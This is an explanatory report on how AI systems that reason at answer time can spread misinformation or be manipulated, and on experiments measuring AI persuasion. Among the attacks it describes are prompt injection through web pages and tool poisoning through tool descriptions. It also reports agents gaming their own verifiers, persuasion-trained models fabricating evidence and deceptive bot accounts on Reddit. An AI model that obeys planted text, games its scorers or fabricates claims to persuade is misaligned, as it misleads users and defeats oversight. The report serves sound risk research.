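# Misinformation and manipulation risks from AI systems that reason at answer time, and audits of their tools and evaluation signals

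## Reasoning at answer time, external tools and evaluation signals

A large language model writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. The first chatbots built on such models gave whatever came out first as the answer. Many systems now do more work before they reply. They write out intermediate steps, search the web, run other programs, and draft several answers of which the user sees one. This is test-time reasoning: the computation a model spends while answering. ("Test time" is the field's name for the period when a finished model is in use, as opposed to the time its developer spends training it.)

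Extra reasoning at answer time often raises accuracy, most clearly in mathematics and programming. Researchers also warn that a system that reasons at length may produce more convincing falsehoods, and that outsiders may be able to steer it through the tools it calls or the scores used to select its answer. Both risks arise in particular parts of the system, which a single example question is enough to identify.

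### One question, step by step

Suppose someone taking an antibiotic asks a chatbot whether a glass of wine with dinner is safe.

The model first receives a prompt that begins with instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. The prompt also contains the user's question and a list, added by the application, of the tools the model may call. The question may already contain errors, for example if the user misread the name on a medicine box or left out a second medicine. The company can also word its instructions so that answers favour its products.

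The model then writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before its answer. Here it might identify the drug, recall that some antibiotics react badly with alcohol, and decide to check the official leaflet. Users may see the trace in full, as a summary or not at all. What the model recalls comes from training data that ends at a certain date. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a system that has no live data and confidently states an old share price when a user asks for the current one. A mistake at this stage tends to spread because later steps build on the text so far.

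A model's visible reasoning trace may not show how it reached its answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, call such a trace "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism". It can omit the factor that determined the answer, or justify a choice that a bias had already produced.

Then the model searches the web. It writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is reading. This is probably the step most exposed to manipulation and error. The company's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page all reach the model as text, so a sentence planted on the page can work as an instruction. The page may also be wrong. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points to search agents that present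 biased or outdated evidence in a plausible, well-formatted answer, a danger that grows when users do not check the sources. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) deals with how even true statements can do harm. A page might correctly state that alcohol does not weaken a particular antibiotic, and the model might take that to mean the combination is safe.

The system now repeats the work, say eight times, varying the searches and wording somewhat each time. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a real method of this kind, which samples several search runs and then verifies them. The eight drafts come from one model, so they are less independent than they look, and if the top search result is wrong, all eight may repeat the error.

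Finally, a scorer rates the drafts, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. Suppose five drafts advise against the wine, two make their advice depend on the dose, and one calls the wine harmless in confident prose with a link. If the scorer tends to rate confident prose highly, the user gets the eighth draft and sees no sign that the other seven differed.

### Tools and the text that describes them

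An external tool is anything outside the model that it can call while answering, such as a search engine, a database, a calculator or a payment service. The model identifies which tools exist from their tool descriptions, passages of text that explain what each tool does and how to call it.

Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers the tools. The application requests the tools' names and descriptions from the server and gives them to the model. When the model writes a call, the application passes it to the server and returns the result. With this standard, developers don't have to build a new connection for every tool. It also lets whoever runs the server, often a third party, write text that the model reads before it calls any tool. In an attack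 called tool poisoning, someone places instructions or false claims in a tool's description so that the model acts on them.

Mistakes also do more harm with some tools than with others. A bad search result leads to a bad sentence, which a careful reader may still catch. When a tool sends money or alters a record, a small misinterpretation becomes a change in the outside world that may be hard to detect or reverse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists this problem as "action amplification".

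### Scorers and best-of-N

An evaluation signal is a score, test result or judgement that serves to choose, reward or assess a model's outputs, and a scorer is whatever produces it. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, sort scorers by how they work:

- Rule-based scorers apply fixed checks, for instance on format or on a match with a known answer. They are easy to inspect and easy to trip up: a rule may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.
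- Discriminative scorers are models that developers have trained to put a number on an answer. The usual name is reward model.
- Generative scorers are language models that write a critique and then a verdict. Papers often call them judges.
- Symbolic scorers translate the reasoning into logic or a program, which a machine can check formally.

Any of these can look at the final answer alone (an outcome check) or go through the reasoning step by step (a process check).

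Only part of this range is available for the wine question. Li and colleagues divide tasks by what can verify them. A program can check a sum, a piece of code or a formal proof. The state of an environment can show whether an agent booked the flight. Most medical and factual answers have no such mechanical test and need a judgement, so the result depends partly on the judge's instructions, criteria and blind spots. Misinformation is nearly always a problem that needs judgement, while much of the research on test-time reasoning uses mathematics.

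In best-of-N, the system generates N candidate answers and returns the one a scorer rates highest. The main alternative, majority voting, needs no scorer and returns the most common answer. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) compares the two methods on four sets of mathematics problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single attempt solved 44% of problems on average. With 32 candidates, majority voting solved 50% and best-of-N 53%, but at least one candidate was correct on 67% of problems. So on roughly one problem in seven, the system generated a correct answer but the scorer rated a wrong one higher.

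### Three ways to spend the computation

"More test-time computation" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them need not hold for the others.

A system can reason for longer, by writing a longer trace or revising its draft several times, or it can produce more drafts and select among them. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, tested both revision and selection, which failed in different ways. Revision can repair a bad draft or spoil a good one. On reasoning questions with known answers, 60.3% of first drafts were right, rising to 68.1% after two rounds of revision, then dipping to 67.3% after three and reaching 68.8% after four. Whether another round helps depends on how good the drafts already are. If 80% of them are right, and a round fixes a fifth of the wrong ones but ruins a twentieth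 of the right ones, accuracy stays the same.

Adding drafts raises the chance that at least one is good, but also the chance that the scorer overrates a bad one. In the same study, going from 4 to 48 drafts raised accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 74.2% to 81.0% when a scorer chose the answer. A plain majority vote over the 48 drafts did slightly better, at 82.4%.

The remaining method changes the model while it is in use. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct and adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely. V and colleagues would not count this as test-time scaling, which they define as leaving the weights unchanged. A misleading web page affects only one reply when the model uses longer reasoning or more drafts, unless the system also keeps a memory between sessions. But if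 the system retrains the model on a wrong majority answer to the wine question, that can change what the next user is told. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the method reinforces whatever behaviour dominates the incoming data, including harmful behaviour. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an external tool before they count as rewards, though this repair is only as reliable as the tool.

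*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) argues against calling more reasoning better or worse in general. Extra computation may help when some of it is used for verification. A system that learns to decline hard questions can score higher on accuracy mainly because it answers fewer questions.

### Misinformation, persuasion and manipulation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive. An old health page that wrongly says an antibiotic is safe to take with alcohol is misinformation, and it is also disinformation if a seller posted it knowing the claim was false. A chatbot that repeats the seller's claim passes on disinformation without any intent of its own, but the harm to the user is the same.

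Persuasion offers reasons that the target can inspect, while manipulation deceives the target or bypasses their judgement. An answer that quotes the leaflet's warning and links to it is persuasion. Inventing a clinical trial is manipulation, and so is playing on the user's fear of seeming rude at dinner, even if every sentence is true. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures propensity, which is whether the model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, which is whether people's beliefs or behaviour change.

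The literature uses terms such as "misinformation" loosely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts misinformation under "Persuasion and Manipulation", together with disinformation, impersonation and phishing, which makes it easy to use a finding about one to support a claim about another. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) helps by separating three questions. How often a system writes false statements is a question about its capability. Whether people believe them depends on who uses the system and how the product presents its output. Any wider loss of trust in shared sources depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. Measuring how often a system writes false statements is therefore not enough to establish whether people believe them or whether trust declines.

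"Strategic manipulation" is more confusing still, because the phrase has two senses in discussions of these systems.

In one sense of manipulation, an outsider influences the system by shaping what its tools return or what its scorer rewards. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) studies marketing claims inserted into search snippets to sway an agent's choice between products. Some models accepted the claims without question, and some also marked down competing products whose listings did not mention the same point. Suspicion alone may not protect a system. In the simulated tasks of *Beyond Belief* (2026), models acted on false notices that they had explicitly marked as untrustworthy.

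The system can also do the manipulating, either by gaming its own score or by manipulating people. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) studies an agent that could query its checking program before committing to a claim. The agent kept the claims that passed, but their faithfulness fell on a separate test. The study is small (one model, six tasks), and part of the fall may come from how the checker scores simple cases. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines models trained with a reward only for successful persuasion. They were supposed to argue from a supplied set of evidence, but they fabricated more evidence as training went on.

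Neither result requires a plan to deceive. A process that keeps whatever scores well will keep answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes, whether or not anything in the system represents them as mistakes. The remedies also differ, because securing a search tool against outsiders does not fix a reward that favors fabricated answers.

### How the papers state these risks

Papers on reasoning methods often give these risks and their safeguards only a sentence or two, in a closing statement on broader impact. *Beyond the Frontier*, for example, warns there that better reasoning could speed up the production of "convincing but incorrect outputs when the underlying verifier signals are imperfect". The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's experiments are on mathematics problems and do not measure whether anyone finds the wrong answers convincing.

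*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) mentions large-scale misinformation as a possible misuse of more efficient reasoning. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) mentions misinformation campaigns and recommends content filtering, audit logging and rate limiting. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) is more specific. It warns that a scorer that is confident about wrong steps may amplify them, so deployers need calibration, monitoring and validation in each domain. *interwhen* (2026), also about checking answers at test time, justifies its reply on societal impact in one line, saying that it aims to make reasoning more verifiable in general.

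These statements are probably similar partly because of the checklist used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The checklist has a question about negative impacts, and its guidance gives disinformation as an example of a harm and monitoring for misuse as an example of a remedy. Liang and Kawaguchi reprint the checklist with their answers. Such statements are best read as hypotheses that other work has to test.

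### Audits, monitoring and limits on use

The safeguards named in these statements do different jobs. An audit is a planned examination of a particular version of a component or system, at a given time, against stated criteria. For the antibiotic question, auditors might assemble several hundred questions about medicines with answers from pharmacists, run the questions through the chatbot, and inspect the tools and the scorer separately. Weidinger and colleagues note that an audit can also cover an organisation's governance and documentation. An audit's weakness is that its findings can quickly go out of date, because the search results, the tool descriptions or the model may change the following week.

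Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a system in use to detect failures as they occur. It covers the questions people really ask, but those questions come without a reference answer, such as a pharmacist's, to check the system's answer against. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) states that its method of finding confident errors needs items with known answers, so it suits periodic evaluation but cannot serve as a live safety filter.

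A limit on use restricts what the system may do or where people may rely on it. For example, the chatbot might quote the leaflet and refer the user to a pharmacist without giving its own verdict. For systems that act, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes tool permissions that deny access by default when something fails, and independent approval for high-risk actions. Such a limit can prevent harm from an error that no auditor or monitor has found, but it also withholds correct answers.

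## How persuasive AI conversation is, in experiments and in ordinary use

A false answer does most of its harm when someone believes it, so the risk depends on how much a chatbot can change people's minds. In experiments where people discuss a set issue with an AI, it now changes their opinions more than champion debaters do. But in an eight-week experiment on everyday chatbot use, opinions hardly changed. Researchers disagree about which result better indicates how chatbots affect elections and public opinion.

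### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems with several groups of people, from members of the public to world champion debaters. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and they published the plan for each experiment before collecting the data.

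In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. Another group, the active control, chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. A persuader's effect is the average final agreement of the people it talked to minus that of the control group. If those averages were 62 and 50, the effect would be 12 percentage points, which would not mean that 12 in every 100 people changed sides. Because the control group also rated the proposal twice and talked to an AI, the comparison removes any change caused by those steps alone.

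By this measure, ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, the top performers from a separate persuasion tournament by 7.2, and the 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. AI beat them by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), and in a later experiment it beat professional canvassers by 5.9.

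Then 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Their results improved by 1.0 point, too little to tell apart from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, which brought the difference to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half.

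The advantage therefore most likely comes from the number of claims the AI makes. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, persuasion rose closely with that number, whether or not the claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that suits a given listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Test-time reasoning probably contributed little, since a reply that arrives in under a second leaves hardly any time for a long reasoning trace, though the experiments did not vary reasoning separately.

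In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking with an AI. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

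Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had left a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

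### Seven models and the campaign advertisement

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with a form of persuasion that campaigns already buy. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage or about cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The researchers then measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side. Each point in these results is one more person in every hundred, so the results cannot be compared with shifts on a 0-to-100 scale.

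On immigration, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. The researchers took the video's figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples, which gave 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots also had far more room to argue, with more than 600 words in a typical conversation.

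Anthropic's Claude models came first in both experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 was usually last. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models fell in between. But the order depends on the instructions. Some chatbots received a plain request to persuade, and others received a prompt to persuade with facts and evidence. These are the average shifts, in percentage points, that Chen and colleagues measured with each:

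| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

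GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Claude and Grok's gains with the information prompt are small relative to their uncertainty, but GPT became less persuasive with it in both experiments. The team that tested the debaters gave every model an information prompt when measuring opinions, so it may have underestimated how persuasive GPT models can be.

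The two teams also differ on what makes a conversation persuasive. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Urging the person to do something concrete, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with larger shifts, while citing sources and numbers had none. These are correlations, and a chatbot may make such appeals mostly to people who are already being persuaded. All seven models date from 2025, so the ranking describes a past generation of models. The dependence on prompts is probably the more lasting result, because it means a test with a single prompt can miss a model's most persuasive behaviour.

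### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI systems spent about seven minutes urging people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI's urging raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

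The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Prompting the model to give information about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but in the second experiment it gained the fewest signatures of eight strategies (16.2 points). A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies gained the most (23.7). Across conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. They had only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

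One likely reason for the mismatch is that opinions shifted mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign may therefore be able to use AI to get people to act without changing their minds, and studies that measure only opinions would miss this.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about a subject the researchers had picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They built a general-purpose chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the eight-week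 experiment.

For one group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified assistant. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, and the others had a conversation about autumn.

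Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

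Weak models do not explain the small effect. In a separate test, a single conversation about UBI moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose instead. On the platform, DeepSeek ran with reasoning off and Claude with it on, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reasoning.

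### Why so little got through

Overall, the assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Most other political issues would have offered even fewer opportunities, since immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion for 0.04%.

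Some people never heard the assigned argument, but that does not explain the whole gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those additional people, dividing the average shift of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.068 for each of them, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

The shorter message probably explains some of the rest. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in overt ones. Velez and colleagues also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

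Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimate per person reached rises to 0.14. This subgroup was not random, but the higher estimate fits the fading seen in the follow-up to the debater experiments.

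An operator could have the assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### What the field experiment leaves open

The study covers one issue, universal basic income (UBI), and one way of influencing users, in which a company quietly changes its own chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects.

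The result offers little reassurance, though, about questions that users raise themselves. Someone who asks whether wine is safe with an antibiotic has raised the subject and wants an answer, so any false reply reaches someone who wants the information. The same holds for a voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for. Requests for voting advice are rare, making up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

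Velez and colleagues also did not test the effect of false news. The hidden instruction was to make a case for or against UBI, with no request to invent facts, and nobody tampered with the search results. They say that biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they measured. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that researchers believe was built to influence what chatbots say about candidates. Such material could enter an answer through an ordinary search, without the chatbot's owner taking part.

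The experiment also doesn't cover many coordinated accounts. Each participant talked to one assistant in private, whereas a crowd of fake accounts can make an opinion look popular or repeat it in several places at once. A determined company could also train a model to persuade, instead of only instructing it to. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so they did not measure how long the effect lasts.

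### Whether laboratory persuasion carries over

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasion measured in experiments does not carry over to ordinary use. It reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, the results should be visible by now. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet they lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli's explanation is that study participants have already agreed to pay attention, while getting people's attention is the hard part everywhere else.

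The election result is weak evidence because many things decide an election, and an advertisement made with AI is not the kind of conversation that the experiments tested. The text-message figure is more informative because it shows how a low reply rate could keep a campaign from achieving much, even with an extremely persuasive chatbot. If the conversations won over 20 of every 100 people who replied, about as many as in the overt test on UBI, a reply rate of 1.7% would mean a shift of about a third of a percentage point among all the voters contacted.

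Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also sees getting voters' attention as the main obstacle, but cites an estimate that includes the cost of doing so. By that estimate, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI would therefore make campaigning somewhat cheaper, but its advantage would be much smaller than the laboratory results might suggest.

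The best counterexample comes from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where attention is not scarce because people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Linch describes how researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts there using GPT-4o. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, while OpenAI's own test of the model on similar written arguments had put it at about the 78th. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch points out that ethical rules keep such tactics out of most experiments, which may therefore underestimate what a malicious operator could do. Even so, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

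No one in this debate disputes that AI is persuasive once a person is listening. The disagreement is over how often people listen, which is a narrower question than the essay titles suggest. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Chatbots may also get more opportunities to persuade as people bring them more questions.

### Two influence campaigns

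Tadepalli also calls AI-assisted foreign propaganda ineffective, based on OpenAI's first report on such operations. None of the five operations in that report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations in six categories. OpenAI placed a later case at the low end of Category 2, finding activity on multiple platforms but little evidence that real people had picked up or widely shared the content.

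Newer cases have gone further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one campaign from Russia and one from Iran, which scored 5 and 4 respectively. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Several of these fabrications reached so many people that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them. But local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, seem to have produced much of the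 centre's published material themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, pitched articles under their names, and used ChatGPT to polish the drafts and the letters to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers.

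These cases show that "ineffective" no longer describes every such operation. They are poor evidence for AI's persuasive power, though, because the campaigns reached their audiences through editors, forged leaks and unwitting staff. In OpenAI's words, they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. A high score on the scale also doesn't establish that anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. The Iranian operators also tried something closer to automated persuasion, generating batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk reports that these drew few likes, views or replies.

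## What extra computation does to accuracy and to readers' trust

The AI that beat champion debaters had almost no time to reason before it replied, but extra computation could still add to the risk. A system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, reason for longer before it writes, or show the reader its reasoning trace. The clearest evidence is for choosing among drafts, which made weaker models noticeably more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The evidence on longer reasoning is more mixed, and most of it comes from tests without human readers.

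### The best of twelve replies

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, with 76,977 UK adults. In 2025, participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect the same way as in the later debater experiments.

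In part of the study, the researchers used 56,283 conversations they had already collected to train a copy of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would persuade the listener. At every turn of a new conversation, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-N selection based on predicted persuasion, with no check on whether a reply is true.

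Selection made two open models, a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1, more persuasive. Without it, a conversation moved opinions by 7.3 points, and selection added 2.32 points, or about a third. The small version became at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o release of August 2024. But the accurate share of the models' factual claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations hardly changed persuasion (0.26 points, which could be chance) and raised the accurate share by 4.89 points.

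With commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, selection had a much smaller effect. It made no difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another, for a combined estimate of 0.63 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. They also think their method understates what selection can do, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy, so the scorer could not choose between strategies.

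Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots with or without selection, so the gain in persuasion is very likely a real effect of selection. But the study compared one draft with at least 12, so it cannot show whether 50 drafts would persuade better than 12 or lower accuracy further.

### More claims, and more of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their most and least persuasive conditions to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims, such as "the minimum wage rose last April", that a model makes in a conversation. Opinions such as "workers deserve better" don't count. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be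 persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

Extra claims explain only a small part of the gain from selection. Choosing among 12 replies gave the open models 1.15 more claims per conversation, and at 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The scorer presumably also selected for other qualities, such as how well a reply answered what the listener had just written.

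When models made more claims, a smaller share of them tended to be accurate. A language model with web search checked the claims and rated 81% as accurate overall, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

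This pattern has two possible explanations. False claims may themselves persuade people, since an invented statistic can fit an argument perfectly, or they may be a by-product of making so many claims. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, raises the second possibility in *How do AI models persuade?*, its account of the study. The account suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and fill the rest of the conversation with weaker material.

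To separate the two, the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the study's conditions, the number of inaccurate claims was also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Both results favour the by-product explanation. The first is weak evidence, though, because inaccuracy rose too little to show much about how fabrication affects persuasion.

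Listeners hear the false claims whichever explanation is right. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. Such a system made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

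### Reasoning before replying

A system can also spend computation on reasoning before it writes its argument. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) switched this reasoning on and off, but their audience was other language models. In the main test, one model first answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and a second model then argued for a particular wrong option. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the first model switched to that option.

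When the persuader reasoned but sent only its finished argument, the persuasion rate fell by 8.7 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for the small model Hunyuan-7B. Zhao, Li and colleagues think that reasoning may have brought conflicting material into the argument. This is plausible because the persuader had to defend a wrong answer, and a longer reasoning trace gives the right answer more chances to appear.

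Sending the trace along with the argument made a much bigger difference, raising the persuasion rate by 21 points on average. The trace's content had little to do with this increase. In a test that replaced the trace with other text, the rate was 46.3% with no trace and 65.8% with the real one. It was 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length, 61.6% with random text, and 70.9% with a single sentence repeating the conclusion over and over. Only another model's trace on the same question, which often did not match the argument, lowered the rate below the no-trace level, to 32.4%.

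A page of random text would hardly convince a person, so this result probably does not carry over to human readers. It matters more when a language model does the scoring, because the model may prefer a draft for its length. Models that reasoned before responding to a persuader were also less likely to give up a correct answer, by 3.4 points when they saw only the argument and by 10.4 points when they also saw the persuader's trace.

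*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that include people. The experiments use a game to test o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, and the other player knows only some of the proposals' effects. Revealing two particular facts wins the game, but revealing everything makes a different proposal look best. In the harder version, the persuader must also find out what the other player knows and values.

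The first opponent was a program that responded only to relevant facts. When persuaders were not shown what the program knew and valued, o3 won 6% of games and human persuaders won 29%. When they were shown this information, o3 won 65% and humans 22%. Human players then took the program's place, acting as someone with assigned values. Against them, o3 won 51% of games even without being shown the information, compared with 34% for human persuaders, but with only about 40 games on each side, that gap could be due to chance. o3's lead was statistically clear only when it could see the other player's knowledge and values, and the same was true in a final experiment on people's real beliefs.

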